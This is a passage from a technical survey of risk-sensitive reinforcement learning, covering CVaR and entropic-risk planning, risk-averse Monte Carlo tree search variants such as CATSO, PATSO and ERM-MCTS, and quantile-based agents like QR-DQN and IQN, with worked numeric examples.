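Discounting needs one adjustment. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, update the stock c after each reward r by

$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

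Dividing by γ converts past rewards into the units of the current step. If $c_t$ is the stock at step t and $G_t$ is the discounted return from step t onward, then

$$c_t + G_t = \frac{c_0 + G_0}{\gamma^t}.$$

Starting the stock at −b makes the right-hand side negative exactly when the whole game falls short of the target. The factor γᵗ scales every possible shortfall at step t equally, so it does not change which action is best. The method only works for objectives that rank actions the same way after such scaling. The shortfall meets this condition, but entropic risk needs a different remedy when γ is below 1, because scaling can change how its exponential ranks actions.

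Stock makes the planning problem larger. It can take any value, so a planner has to cover a continuous range of scores in every position, which many researchers have considered inefficient. Stock also grows because it is divided by γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, a stock of 1 grows to about 150 after 500 steps without reward.

### One Pong agent, many requested scores

Ávila Pires and colleagues used the idea in an Atari agent, DηN (pronounced "din"). It combines stock with QR-DQN, a version of DQN that learns quantiles of the return. The agent's choices depend on both the stock and the state of the game, so the user can change what the agent aims for by changing the starting stock, without further training.

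Ávila Pires and colleagues demonstrated this in Pong, where the final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. Ignoring discounting, a starting stock of −5 makes stock plus return equal zero exactly when the agent wins by 5. An agent that tries to bring this sum close to zero therefore tries to win by 5, and with a starting stock of 5, it tries to lose by 5. By changing the starting stock, the researchers got a single trained agent to obtain various specific scores within a range. An ordinary DQN agent has no such setting and tries to win by as much as possible.

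The experiment gives good evidence that a neural network can learn to use stock, which static CVaR requires. It doesn't test risk aversion, because an agent that aims for a particular score has to avoid overshooting it, whereas CVaR penalises only shortfalls. To maximise CVaR, the user would also have to find the right target b for the chosen τ. Pong is also an easy case for stock, because every point changes the score by exactly 1. In a game with scores in the thousands, the network would have to learn sensible behaviour over a much wider range of stock values. The paper's optimality guarantees cover its exact planning methods, which a trained network only approximates.

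### The entropic recursion

Entropic risk needs no stock. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, derive its step-by-step form from two properties. Write ERM_β(G) for the entropic value of a return G at caution β. The first property is that applying the measure in stages gives the same result as applying it once:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G \mid X)\big),$$

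where X is anything the agent learns along the way, such as the result of round one. The original two-round game confirms it. At β = 1, one round is worth −ln(0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1e), or about 0.506, and two rounds are worth twice that, 1.012. Applying the formula directly to the totals 2, 0 and −2 also gives 1.012. Static and nested entropic risk are therefore the same thing in an undiscounted game.

The other property deals with discounting. Multiplying a return by a constant c has the same effect as changing the caution:

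$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(cG) = c\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta c}(G).$$

A return that starts h steps into the game counts for γʰ of its face value, so the planner has to judge it with caution βγʰ. For scores, the recursion is

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^h}\big(r + \gamma V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

Santos and colleagues use the same recursion, written for costs, as the target of their tree search.

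The caution parameter shrinks at every step, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the game goes on. At γ = 0.99, it falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. In the earlier choice between a sure 2 points and the 500-point treasure gamble, an entropic planner takes the sure 2 whenever its caution is above about 0.0426. With a starting caution of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it refuses the gamble at the start of the game but accepts it from about step 85.

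This decline in caution is correct under the objective, because by step 85 discounting has shrunk both the prize and the loss to 43% of their size, and entropic risk is nearly neutral for small gambles. It may still not be what the user wanted. If the user judges the agent on undiscounted scores, a disaster at step 500 lowers the score as much as one at step 5, yet the agent is almost risk-neutral by step 500. Keeping β constant at every step makes the agent more cautious late in the game, but the agent then no longer maximises the entropic value of the discounted return.

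Because the agent's caution changes from step to step, the best action in a position can also depend on how many steps have been played, even in a game with no time limit. The policy must therefore track the step count, although it needs neither randomness nor a memory of the score. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that for undiscounted total reward, a policy that depends only on the current position is optimal. The result allows both gains and losses but requires that play eventually ends, as it does in most games. They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for much risk-averse learning.

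An agent can also use entropic risk when it is unsure of the game's odds. Hau and colleagues assume that the odds are redrawn at every step from the agent's beliefs. An agent using entropic risk then plays exactly as if the average of those odds were the true odds, so this kind of uncertainty does not make it more cautious. The result does not cover odds that are unknown but fixed for the whole game, such as a brick's constant but unknown chance of surviving a hit.

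The same paper uses the recursion to plan for *entropic value at risk* (EVaR), which has a tail level τ like CVaR and does not depend on the unit of scoring:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_{\beta > 0} \Big\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) + \frac{\ln \tau}{\beta} \Big\}.$$

The planner solves the entropic problem for many values of β and keeps the plan with the highest result. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same τ. In the original two-round game at τ = 0.1, EVaR is about −0.95, compared with −0.2 for static CVaR and −2 for nested CVaR, so an EVaR planner would only slightly prefer playing the game over taking a sure −1.

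### CVaR as a game against an adversary

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to plan for static CVaR without tracking the score. The method relies on a third way of writing CVaR, as the lowest average return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of whole plays without multiplying any of them by more than 1/τ. The adversary does this by putting all the probability on the worst fraction τ of plays, whose average return is CVaR.

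To plan step by step, the adversary spends this power gradually. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, set out the rules for costs. For scores, they are:

1. The state includes a budget y between 0 and 1, which starts at τ.
2. The agent chooses an action a.
3. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) of at most 1/y. The new probabilities must still add up to 1.
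4. The game moves to s′, and the budget becomes y × ξ(s′).

The corresponding recursion is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big)\big].$$

The adversary's power grows as its budget shrinks, from none at a budget of 1 to unlimited at 0. In the game with the optional second round, the budget starts at 0.1. The adversary multiplies the chance of losing round one by 10, which makes the loss certain and raises the budget to 1. Round two then happens at its true odds, with a mean of 0.5, so the agent plays. The total is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is the correct static CVaR. In nested CVaR, the adversary's budget returns to τ at every step, so over two rounds it can multiply the chance of a double loss by 100.

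Unlike stock, the budget always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can use the same grid of values in any game. The method also seemed to solve the problem for every τ at once, since a user could start the finished plan from any budget.

Rigter and colleagues point out that an agent with a budget of 0 plans for the worst possible outcome, which can be more cautious than the best CVaR requires. Suppose losing the optional second round takes away only 1 point, as in the original game. After a win the budget is 0, so the agent assumes it will lose round two and declines. Its mean is 0.88. If it also played round two after a win, its mean would rise to 1.6 and its CVaR would stay at −0.2. Rigter and colleagues' lexicographic method avoids this loss in mean score by choosing the plan with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR.

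### The flaw in the adversary method

More seriously, the recursion can give the wrong answer. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a single-decision game. A coin flip sends the player to position A or position B. The player scores 10 in position B. In position A, the player chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The tail level is 0.5.

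With the sure 0, every play in the worst half scores 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of plays that score −50 and another 30% that score 10, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the recursion returns 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary assigns to position A. The sure option is then worth 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after the adversary has fixed ζ, so it takes the sure 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and the gamble when ζ is above 0.6. The adversary's best choice is therefore ζ = 0.6, where both options are worth 4. In the real game, the agent must settle on one action in position A without knowing ζ. The adversary would choose ζ = 1 against the sure option, leaving the agent with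 0, and ζ = 0.4 against the gamble, leaving it with −14.

A finer grid of budgets does not help, because the formula itself is wrong. The error can also lead to a bad choice. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, again at τ = 0.5, the recursion calculates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and selects it over another action with a CVaR of 50. That better action is the only optimal one for every τ between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the recursion does not select it at any τ. Raising one reward in the example can make the loss arbitrarily large.

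Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure through the budgets. In the second example, the policy takes one action in the critical position when the budget is at most 0.5 and another when it is higher. The recursion uses a budget of 0.5 there. But the worst half of the policy's actual plays all pass through that position, which requires a budget of 1, and at that budget the policy would take the other action. No set of budgets fits both the worst plays and the policy's own choices. They also prove that the recursion's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR.

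A single plan can't be best for all tail levels either. In the same example, the best plans for τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the critical position with a budget of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each tail level, as stock-based methods already do. They leave open whether a corrected version of the adversary method could work for a single τ.

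These results undercut several published optimality claims. Hau and colleagues list later papers that adopted or extended the 2015 method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. The lexicographic planner of Rigter and colleagues starts from the same equation, so its CVaR is guaranteed to be optimal only in games where that equation holds. A similar recursion that other researchers proposed for EVaR is worse, because it can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues do give a correct recursion for planning with *value at risk*, the single quantile at τ.

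The flaw does not affect stock-based planning, and the adversary method can still find the best plan, as it did in the game with the optional second round. A researcher can check a plan from the adversary method by playing it many times from the start, averaging the worst fraction τ of the final scores, and comparing this measured CVaR with the value the recursion computed. If the recursion's value is well above the measured CVaR, the recursion overestimated the plan's CVaR. If the two agree, the recursion's value is correct for that plan. The plan is then also optimal, provided the recursion was solved accurately, because the recursion's best value is never below the best CVaR that any plan can achieve.

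## Putting the penalty into a tree search

When an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search picks its move, it has only a visit count and a mean return for each action, so it cannot apply the penalty then. It has to apply the penalty earlier, while it still has the individual returns.

### Four places where the penalty can enter

Making a tree search risk-averse usually requires changing more than one of the four parts that matter for risk: what the program stores for each action, how it selects actions on its way down the tree, what value it passes up to the position above, and how it picks the final move.

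Suppose a program stores every return and searches as usual, computing CVaR only when it chooses which move to play. The stored returns then come from continuations that maximise the mean. In the treasure game, a player who goes after the treasure can still back out for −1. If there is no hint and the safe option loses 5 points instead of gaining 2, a mean-maximising search that has moved towards the treasure nearly always presses on, because pressing on averages 194. It stores mostly 500s and −10s, whose CVaR at τ = 0.25 is −10. The program therefore chooses the sure −5, although a cautious player could start towards the treasure, back out and lose only 1 point.

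Such a program also runs most of its simulations on moves with a high mean. A safer move with a slightly lower mean may get so few visits that its estimated CVaR is mostly noise.

If a tree search passes only the ordinary mean of each position up the tree, it hides any risk that lies further ahead. Suppose a move always leads to a position where the player must take the coin flip between 10 and 0. That position has a mean of 5, so the move looks the same as a sure 5. Passing up a cautious value instead fixes this. But if the program then picks its final move by the mean, it still rates an immediate coin flip the same as a sure 5.

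### CATSO and PATSO

In October 2026, Trinh and colleagues published two searches, CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) and PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism), that change all four parts. They differ only in how they store a distribution.

Whenever a simulation takes an action, earns r and reaches the next position s′, the program records one sample for that action:

$$r + \gamma \hat V(s'),$$

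where V̂(s′) is its current cautious estimate of the next position. CATSO gives each action a grid of possible values with a count for each, and adds 1 to the count nearest the sample. PATSO keeps a list of the values it has actually seen, each with a count.

Both programs compute CVaR directly from the counts. Sort the stored values as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ …, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, and let c_j be the sum of the first j probabilities. If k is the first position at which this sum reaches τ, then

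$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{i<k} w_i x_i + (\tau - c_{k-1})\,x_k\Big).$$

Suppose an action has 20 samples: −10 once, 0 three times, 4 ten times and 12 six times. Their mean is 5.1. The running sums of the probabilities are 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 1, so at τ = 0.25 the third value is the last one to count, and only 0.05 of its probability does:

$$\frac{0.05 \times (-10) + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 4}{0.25} = -1.2.$$

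#### Selecting an action

On the way down the tree, the program does not use this −1.2 directly. For each action it takes these steps:

1. It draws a random set of probabilities that is plausible given the counts (a draw from a Dirichlet distribution).
2. It computes the CVaR of the stored values under those probabilities.
3. It adds the bonus $C\,N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_a}$, where N counts visits to the position and $n_a$ counts trials of the action.

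It then takes the action with the highest total. The random draw is a form of *Thompson sampling*, which explores by acting on a plausible guess instead of the best estimate. For the 20 samples above, one draw might assign the four values probabilities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.48 and 0.30, which makes the CVaR −3.5. Another might assign 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.28, which makes it −0.3. The draws vary less as the counts grow.

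The bonus is larger than usual. At a position with 10,000 visits, an action with 100 trials gets a bonus of C, whereas the usual $\sqrt{\ln N / n_a}$ would give 0.3C. The extra exploration helps because an action's samples depend on estimates further down the tree, which keep changing during the search. An action may look bad early only because it was followed by a poor continuation. According to Santos and colleagues, Shah, Xie and Xu argued that the original convergence proof for tree search with the smaller, logarithmic bonus assumed independence that does not hold in a tree, and they used the larger bonus in their own proof.

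#### Passing values up and choosing the move

To value a position, CATSO and PATSO average the CVaRs of its actions, weighted by visits:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(a).$$

This weighted average can differ from the CVaR of all the returns pooled together. In the dice game, if four passes through "bank" each returned 5 and four through "roll" returned 10, 0, 10 and 0, then at τ = 0.25 "bank" has a CVaR of 5 and "roll" has a CVaR of 0, so the weighted average is 2.5. The pooled CVaR is 0, the average of the worst two of the eight returns. The true value is 5, since the player can bank, and the weighted average approaches it as the search comes to visit "bank" almost every time.

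The program passes a single number up the tree from each position, so it never has to combine whole distributions from different levels. It therefore targets nested CVaR, although Trinh and colleagues score the programs on static CVaR in their experiments.

After the last simulation, the program uses the stored counts to compute the CVaR of each action at the top of the tree, with no random draw and no bonus, and plays the action with the highest CVaR.

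#### Starting counts and old samples

CATSO starts every count on its grid at 1, so that no value begins with zero probability. With a fine grid and a small τ, these starting counts affect an action's rating for a long time. Suppose an action always returns 10, and its grid has 101 values from 0 to 10. The starting counts act as 101 imaginary visits spread over the whole grid, and the low ones fall in the tail. At τ = 0.05, the action's rating is about 0.45 after 100 visits, 5.2 after 2,000, and still only 9.0 after 10,000.

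PATSO has no imaginary visits, but it has the opposite weakness. It draws probabilities only for values that have already come up in the search, so a disaster that has not yet happened there has a probability of zero. After a single visit, its random draw always gives the same value, and only the bonus keeps the program exploring.

Neither program revises an old sample when its estimate of the next position improves. Suppose the first five visits to a good move recorded low values because the search had not yet found the right reply. At τ = 0.05, those five samples make up the whole tail until the move has 100 visits. They would affect a mean much less.

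#### What the guarantee covers

Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error of the value at the top of the tree is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ after n simulations, so quadrupling the number of simulations halves the bound. The proof assumes a fixed search depth, bounded rewards, a finite number of chance outcomes and a single best action at every position. It covers CATSO with a grid fixed in advance and PATSO with an unlimited list.

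The tested versions differ from both. The tested CATSO starts with a grid from 0 to 0.01 and stretches it whenever a sample falls outside, moving the old counts to the nearest new values. The proof does not cover this stretching. The tested PATSO caps the length of its list, which adds another error term to the bound.

### Entropic tree search

The program that Santos and colleagues published in January 2026, ERM-MCTS, can pass much simpler information up the tree. Applying entropic risk in stages gives the same result as applying it once, so each action can store the plain discounted return from that point to the end of the simulation. With the sign reversed for scores, the estimate for an action at depth h after n visits is

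$$-\frac{1}{\beta_h}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{-\beta_h x_t}\Big), \qquad \beta_h = \beta\gamma^h,$$

where x₁ to xₙ are the stored returns. The shrinking β_h is the correction for discounting that the entropic recursion requires.

The search differs from ordinary MCTS only in how it selects actions and what it records. Once it has tried every action at a position, it selects the one with the highest estimate plus bonus. With the settings that give the best convergence rate, the bonus has the same form as in CATSO, a constant times $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_a}$. After each simulation, it computes the discounted return from every position on the path and adds that return to the list kept for the action it took there.

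For the 20 samples used above, with β_h = 0.1, the average of the exponentials is 0.711 and the estimate is −10 × ln 0.711, or about 3.4. This lies between the mean of 5.1 and the worst sample of −10.

#### Why the error bound grows so fast

The problem comes from averaging exponentials. At β_h = 1, the single −10 contributes e¹⁰ / 20, or about 1,100, while the other 19 samples together contribute less than 0.2. One simulation therefore almost entirely determines the estimate of −7.0. Without that simulation, the estimate would be 1.8.

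| Estimate | With the −10 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −7.0 | 1.8 |

The factor exp(2βR) in the error bound comes from the largest and smallest values the exponential can take. If every return lies between −R and R, a single exponential can be as large as e^(βR), so the average of n of them can be off by roughly e^(βR)/√n. The program then takes the logarithm of that average, which roughly divides the error by the average itself. Since the average can be as small as e^(−βR), the error can grow to roughly e^(2βR)/√n.

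With R = 12, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the bound by 11. Bringing it back to its earlier value takes about 120 times as many simulations. The program often does far better than this worst case. In two small test games, it came close to the exact optimum in 18 of 19 settings. The bound is still a reason for caution in games with rare, very large losses, where the estimate depends on whether the search happened to sample one.

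A program can value a position by averaging its actions' entropic values, weighted by visits, or by applying the entropic formula to all the returns that passed through it. The two methods agree in ordinary search, which uses means, but they can differ for entropic values. With four passes each through "bank" and "roll" at β = 0.1, the first gives 4.40 and the second gives 4.38. Santos and colleagues prove that both converge to the best achievable entropic value, and their result for the whole tree uses the second method.

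### Averaging utilities instead of returns

A search can also keep its single running mean if it applies the penalty to each return before averaging. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) does this with a *utility function* u, which gives the value of each final score to the user. If u flattens out as the score rises, the planner is risk-averse. With u(x) = √x, "bank" is worth √5, or 2.24, while "roll" is worth half of √10, or 1.58. The search stores these averages and ranks "bank" higher.

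The utility u has to apply to the score of the whole game, including points the player won before the search began. Applying it separately to past and future points would give a different result, since √(9 + 16) is 5 but √9 + √16 is 7. At the end of each simulation, the program therefore adds the points already won to the simulated future points, applies u to the total, and passes the result up the tree. Risk affects the choice much less when the player already has 100 points. Banking 5 more then gives a utility of 10.247, and rolling gives 10.244.

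The choice of zero therefore matters. Hayes and colleagues tested the square root in a task where the total could fall to −150, so they added 150 to every return to avoid square roots of negative numbers. The shift also makes the planner less cautious. With 150 points added, the utilities of "bank" and "roll" differ by less than 0.002.

Their first program, NLU-MCTS, explores with the usual logarithmic bonus. Their second, DMCTS, keeps J running means of utility for each action. After each simulation, the program flips a coin for every one of these means and adds the new utility only on heads, so the means differ more while data are scarce. To select an action, it picks one mean at random for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The spread among the means reflects the search's uncertainty about the average utility, so it guides exploration without making the program more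 cautious. Running time grows in proportion to J. In a randomly generated test problem, performance improved only up to J = 100.

Hayes and colleagues give no convergence guarantee. Santos and colleagues point out that NLU-MCTS amounts to ordinary tree search on a modified game, in which the state includes the score so far and the only reward is the utility of the final total. It therefore has the properties of ordinary tree search. With an exponential utility, it also solves the entropic problem, and Santos and colleagues compared their own program with that version.

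The same construction could be used to optimize static CVaR, which neither CATSO nor PATSO is designed to optimize. Once the target score b in Bäuerle and Ott's formula is fixed, CVaR becomes the average of the utility function b − max(b − G, 0)/τ, where G is the final score. A utility-based search could run once for each of several targets, keep the best target, and hold it fixed for the rest of the game.

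### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Some users find it easier to say how much risk they will accept than how many points they would give up to reduce it. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of a separate cost, such as damage or time spent in danger. The limit rules out plans that exceed it, however large their reward, and has no effect on the others. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of risk.

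Consider three plans:

| Plan | Average reward | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 12 | 5 |
| Bold | 15 | 7 |

With a limit of 5, Middle is the best choice, but no fixed penalty selects it. If the planner subtracts λ times the CVaR from the reward, Bold scores highest for every λ below 1 and Careful for every λ above 1. At λ = 1, those two tie at 8 and Middle scores 7.

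Zhang and colleagues enforce the limit through a penalty that adjusts itself. Their first program, CVaR-MCTS, selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q + \beta_R\,w - \lambda\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}} + \beta_C\,w - B\big), \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n_a}}.$$

Q is the average reward, B is the remaining risk budget, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are constants. The program raises λ when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the estimate is under the budget. The search adds a bonus to the reward of a rarely tried action and also adds to its cost. If λ times $\beta_C$ exceeds $\beta_R$, the added cost outweighs the bonus, and the search starts to avoid unfamiliar actions whether or not they are dangerous.

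Their proofs show that λ converges and that the loss of reward, compared with the best plan within the limit, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ over T simulations. Neither result resolves the example above, where λ would converge to 1 and the penalized scores would not favor Middle. The measure of loss counts only reward, so Bold would appear to do better than the best permitted plan even though it breaks the limit.

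A separate theorem deals with safety. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once each position in the tree has about

$$\frac{4\ln(2/\delta)}{\tau^2\varepsilon^2}$$

visits. Here the cost of one step lies between 0 and 1. For τ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 148,000 visits per position, and halving τ quadruples it. The real requirement is probably higher in long games. The formula has no term for the length of the game, but a total cost that can range up to H needs about H² times as many samples for the same precision.

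The second program, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to each estimated CVaR to cover small samples and errors in a learned model of the game. The margin is proportional to $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N}$, where the user chooses ε₀ and N is the number of visits to the position, so it shrinks with more visits. In a long search, the guaranteed probability of staying within the limit is about 1 − 2e^(−2ε₀²). This is 73% for ε₀ = 1, but for ε₀ = 0.5 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

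### Samples, grids and memory

All the CVaR searches can easily miss a rare disaster because CVaR uses only the worst fraction τ of the samples. If the disaster has a 1% probability, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur in any of an action's first 100 visits, and the estimated CVaR then doesn't account for it.

The shortage gets worse with depth. Of 10,000 simulations through an action, only about 100 reach a next position with a probability of 1%. At τ = 0.05, only five of those 100 fall in that position's tail. Nested CVaR relies heavily on rare bad positions like this.

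Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, work out how this affects the error bounds of a nested search that samples a fixed number of outcomes for every action. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the player cannot see the full state.) One of their bounds contains a factor that depends on the number of steps ahead:

| Steps ahead | Ordinary mean | Nested CVaR, τ = 0.05 |
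|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 443 |

Each extra step adds another factor of 1/τ to the bound, because errors that are small on average may all fall within the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For τ = 0.05, the bound also has a factor of about 4.5 at every depth. Trinh and colleagues' $1/\sqrt{n}$ guarantee leaves its dependence on τ and depth inside the constant, so it cannot be used to calculate how many simulations a deep, cautious search needs.

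A later method, in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), avoids the repeated factor by applying CVaR only to the player's uncertainty about the current state and averaging over everything that happens afterwards. An ordinary planner can then do the search with a changed cost function, and the sampling error in its bound does not depend on τ. This suits a robot that is unsure where it is, but it gives no protection from bad dice rolls in a game where the player sees the whole board, because the current state is known and the method only averages over future rolls.

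#### Errors from compressed storage

The grid adds its own error, which Trinh and colleagues bound by a constant times the grid spacing divided by τ. If returns run from −10 to 500 and the grid has 25 steps, the spacing is 20.4 points, and dividing it by τ = 0.25 gives about 82. This is pessimistic for a single rounding, which moves each sample by at most half the spacing, about 10 points, because CVaR cannot move further than the samples do. But errors can add up over several levels of the tree and each time CATSO stretches its grid.

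PATSO's cap causes a different error. When the list is full and a new value arrives, the program merges the two closest stored values into their weighted average. Suppose the cap is four values and the action with 20 samples now returns 20. The program merges the three 0s and ten 4s into thirteen samples of about 3.1. Merging does not change the mean, but the CVaR at τ = 0.25 comes out at 0.6 instead of −1.0. Merging never lowers CVaR, because replacing two values with their average removes spread, so a cap that is too small makes actions look safer than they are.

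#### How much each action has to store

| Search | What each action stores | Numbers after m visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Visit count and mean return | 2 |
| NLU-MCTS | Visit count and total utility | 2 |
| DMCTS | J totals and J counts | 2J |
| ERM-MCTS | Every sampled return | m |
| CATSO, N grid steps | A count for each grid value | N + 1 |
| PATSO, no cap | Each distinct value and its count | Up to 2m |
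| PATSO, cap of U | At most U values and their counts | Up to 2U |

Trinh and colleagues used between 25 and 100 grid values and between 32 and 128 stored values. CATSO and PATSO therefore need tens to hundreds of numbers where ordinary search needs two. They also take more time, because every selection draws a new set of probabilities for every action. With four actions, 100 grid values and a path of 32 moves, one simulation takes up to 12,800 random draws.

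ERM-MCTS does not need its full list of returns, because its formula uses only the sum of the exponentials and the number of visits. Storing those two numbers for each action would give the same estimate. CVaR can't be simplified this way, because each new return can change which of the old ones belong to the worst fraction. The average shortfall below a fixed target score avoids this problem because it is a running mean.

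## Planning with learned models and learned return distributions

CATSO, PATSO and the other tree searches above need a simulator that produces outcomes with the right probabilities. An agent without one has to learn from play. It can learn the return distribution of each action and use those distributions to choose, or it can learn a model of the game and search inside that. In both cases, its caution only works if the learned distributions or model still include the bad outcomes.

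### Learning quantiles

The Q-learning update settles at the mean of its targets. *Quantile regression* uses steps of unequal size so that the estimate settles at a chosen quantile instead. Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at level u. After observing a return y, the agent updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \alpha u & \text{if } y > \theta, \\ \theta - \alpha(1-u) & \text{if } y < \theta. \end{cases}$$

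If returns fall below the estimate θ with probability p, the average step is α(u − p), so the estimate stops changing on average when p = u. At u = 0.1, a return below the estimate moves it nine times as far as a return above it.

QR-DQN keeps N such estimates for each action, at evenly spaced levels. It does not wait for the end of the game to see a full return. As in Q-learning, it builds targets from the reward and its own estimates for the next state, one target for each quantile there. Suppose N = 3 and the action's estimates are 2, 5 and 8. The action earns 1 point, the next action's estimates are 0, 3 and 9, and γ = 1, so the targets are 1, 4 and 10. Each estimate moves by the average of three steps:

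| Level u | Estimate | Targets below | Targets above | Average step ÷ α | New estimate, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2 | 1 | 4, 10 | (2 × 1/6 − 5/6) / 3 = −1/6 | 1.9 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1, 4 | 10 | (1/2 − 2 × 1/2) / 3 = −1/6 | 4.9 |
| 5/6 | 8 | 1, 4 | 10 | (5/6 − 2 × 1/6) / 3 = +1/6 | 8.1 |

The estimates move apart because the targets are more spread out. Each update depends only on whether the target is above or below the estimate, so a target of 1,000 gives the same update as a target of 10 if both are above the estimate. This keeps a single extreme result from moving the estimates too far. In practice, the steps shrink when a target is very close to the estimate.

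However, learned quantiles can miss very rare disasters entirely. The lowest of N quantile levels is 1/(2N), which is about 1% for 51 quantiles and 0.25% for 200. Even perfectly learned estimates leave out a disaster rarer than that, so no risk measure computed from them can account for it.

### Implicit quantile networks

The implicit quantile network (IQN) of Dabney and colleagues takes the level u as an input alongside the screen, rather than using a fixed list of levels, and outputs the return at that level for each action. The network turns u into 64 cosine values, passes them through a learned layer, and multiplies the result by features computed from the screen. For each update, the program draws some levels at random for the estimates and others for the targets, then applies the quantile update to every pair. Eight draws of each gave most of the long-run benefit.

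To choose an action, the risk-neutral version draws 32 levels between 0 and 1 and averages the outputs. To maximise CVaR, the agent only has to draw the levels between 0 and τ instead. For any other distortion measure, the agent replaces each level u with D(u).

The change affects which action the agent picks, both in play and when it forms a learning target from the next state. The learning update still uses levels across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the network learns the ordinary return distribution of a cautious policy, including the good outcomes. Changing τ after training does not give the full effect of retraining, because the stored distributions are still based on all later moves following the old τ.

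### What a cautious IQN agent optimises

Because IQN learns undistorted return distributions, it avoids the compounding pessimism of nested CVaR. In the earlier game with two compulsory rounds, IQN with accurate estimates would compute the static CVaR of −0.2 at τ = 0.1, rather than the nested CVaR of −2.

The agreement with static CVaR ends once the player has a choice later in the game. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two decisions. Each time, the player chooses between a sure −5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The tail level is 0.1.

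At the second decision, the gamble has a CVaR of −10, so the agent takes the sure −5. At the first decision, gambling now leads to 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, and the safe option leads to −10. The agent takes the safe option twice and always scores −10. Gambling twice gives 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 178 and its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90}{0.1} = 79.$$

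(Zhou and colleagues' table has 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1.) The agent's average score fell by 188 points, and its worst tenth of plays also got 89 points worse.

IQN's rule therefore does not, in general, maximise either form of CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits Lim and Malik with showing this in 2022 for all methods that pick actions this way. Dabney and colleagues had left open whether learning with a distorted measure converges.

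Zhou and colleagues fix this by judging each action by the return of the whole game, including past rewards. Their agent learns a return distribution for each history, meaning the sequence of states and actions so far. The method depends on leaving rewards out of this history. At the second decision, after a gamble, the agent still treats its past return as 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Adding a second gamble gives a CVaR of 79 and adding the sure −5 gives −15, so the agent gambles. If the agent could see that it had lost the first gamble, its past return would be a known −10, which would shift both options equally, and it would go back to choosing the sure −5.

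#### Checking the learned distributions

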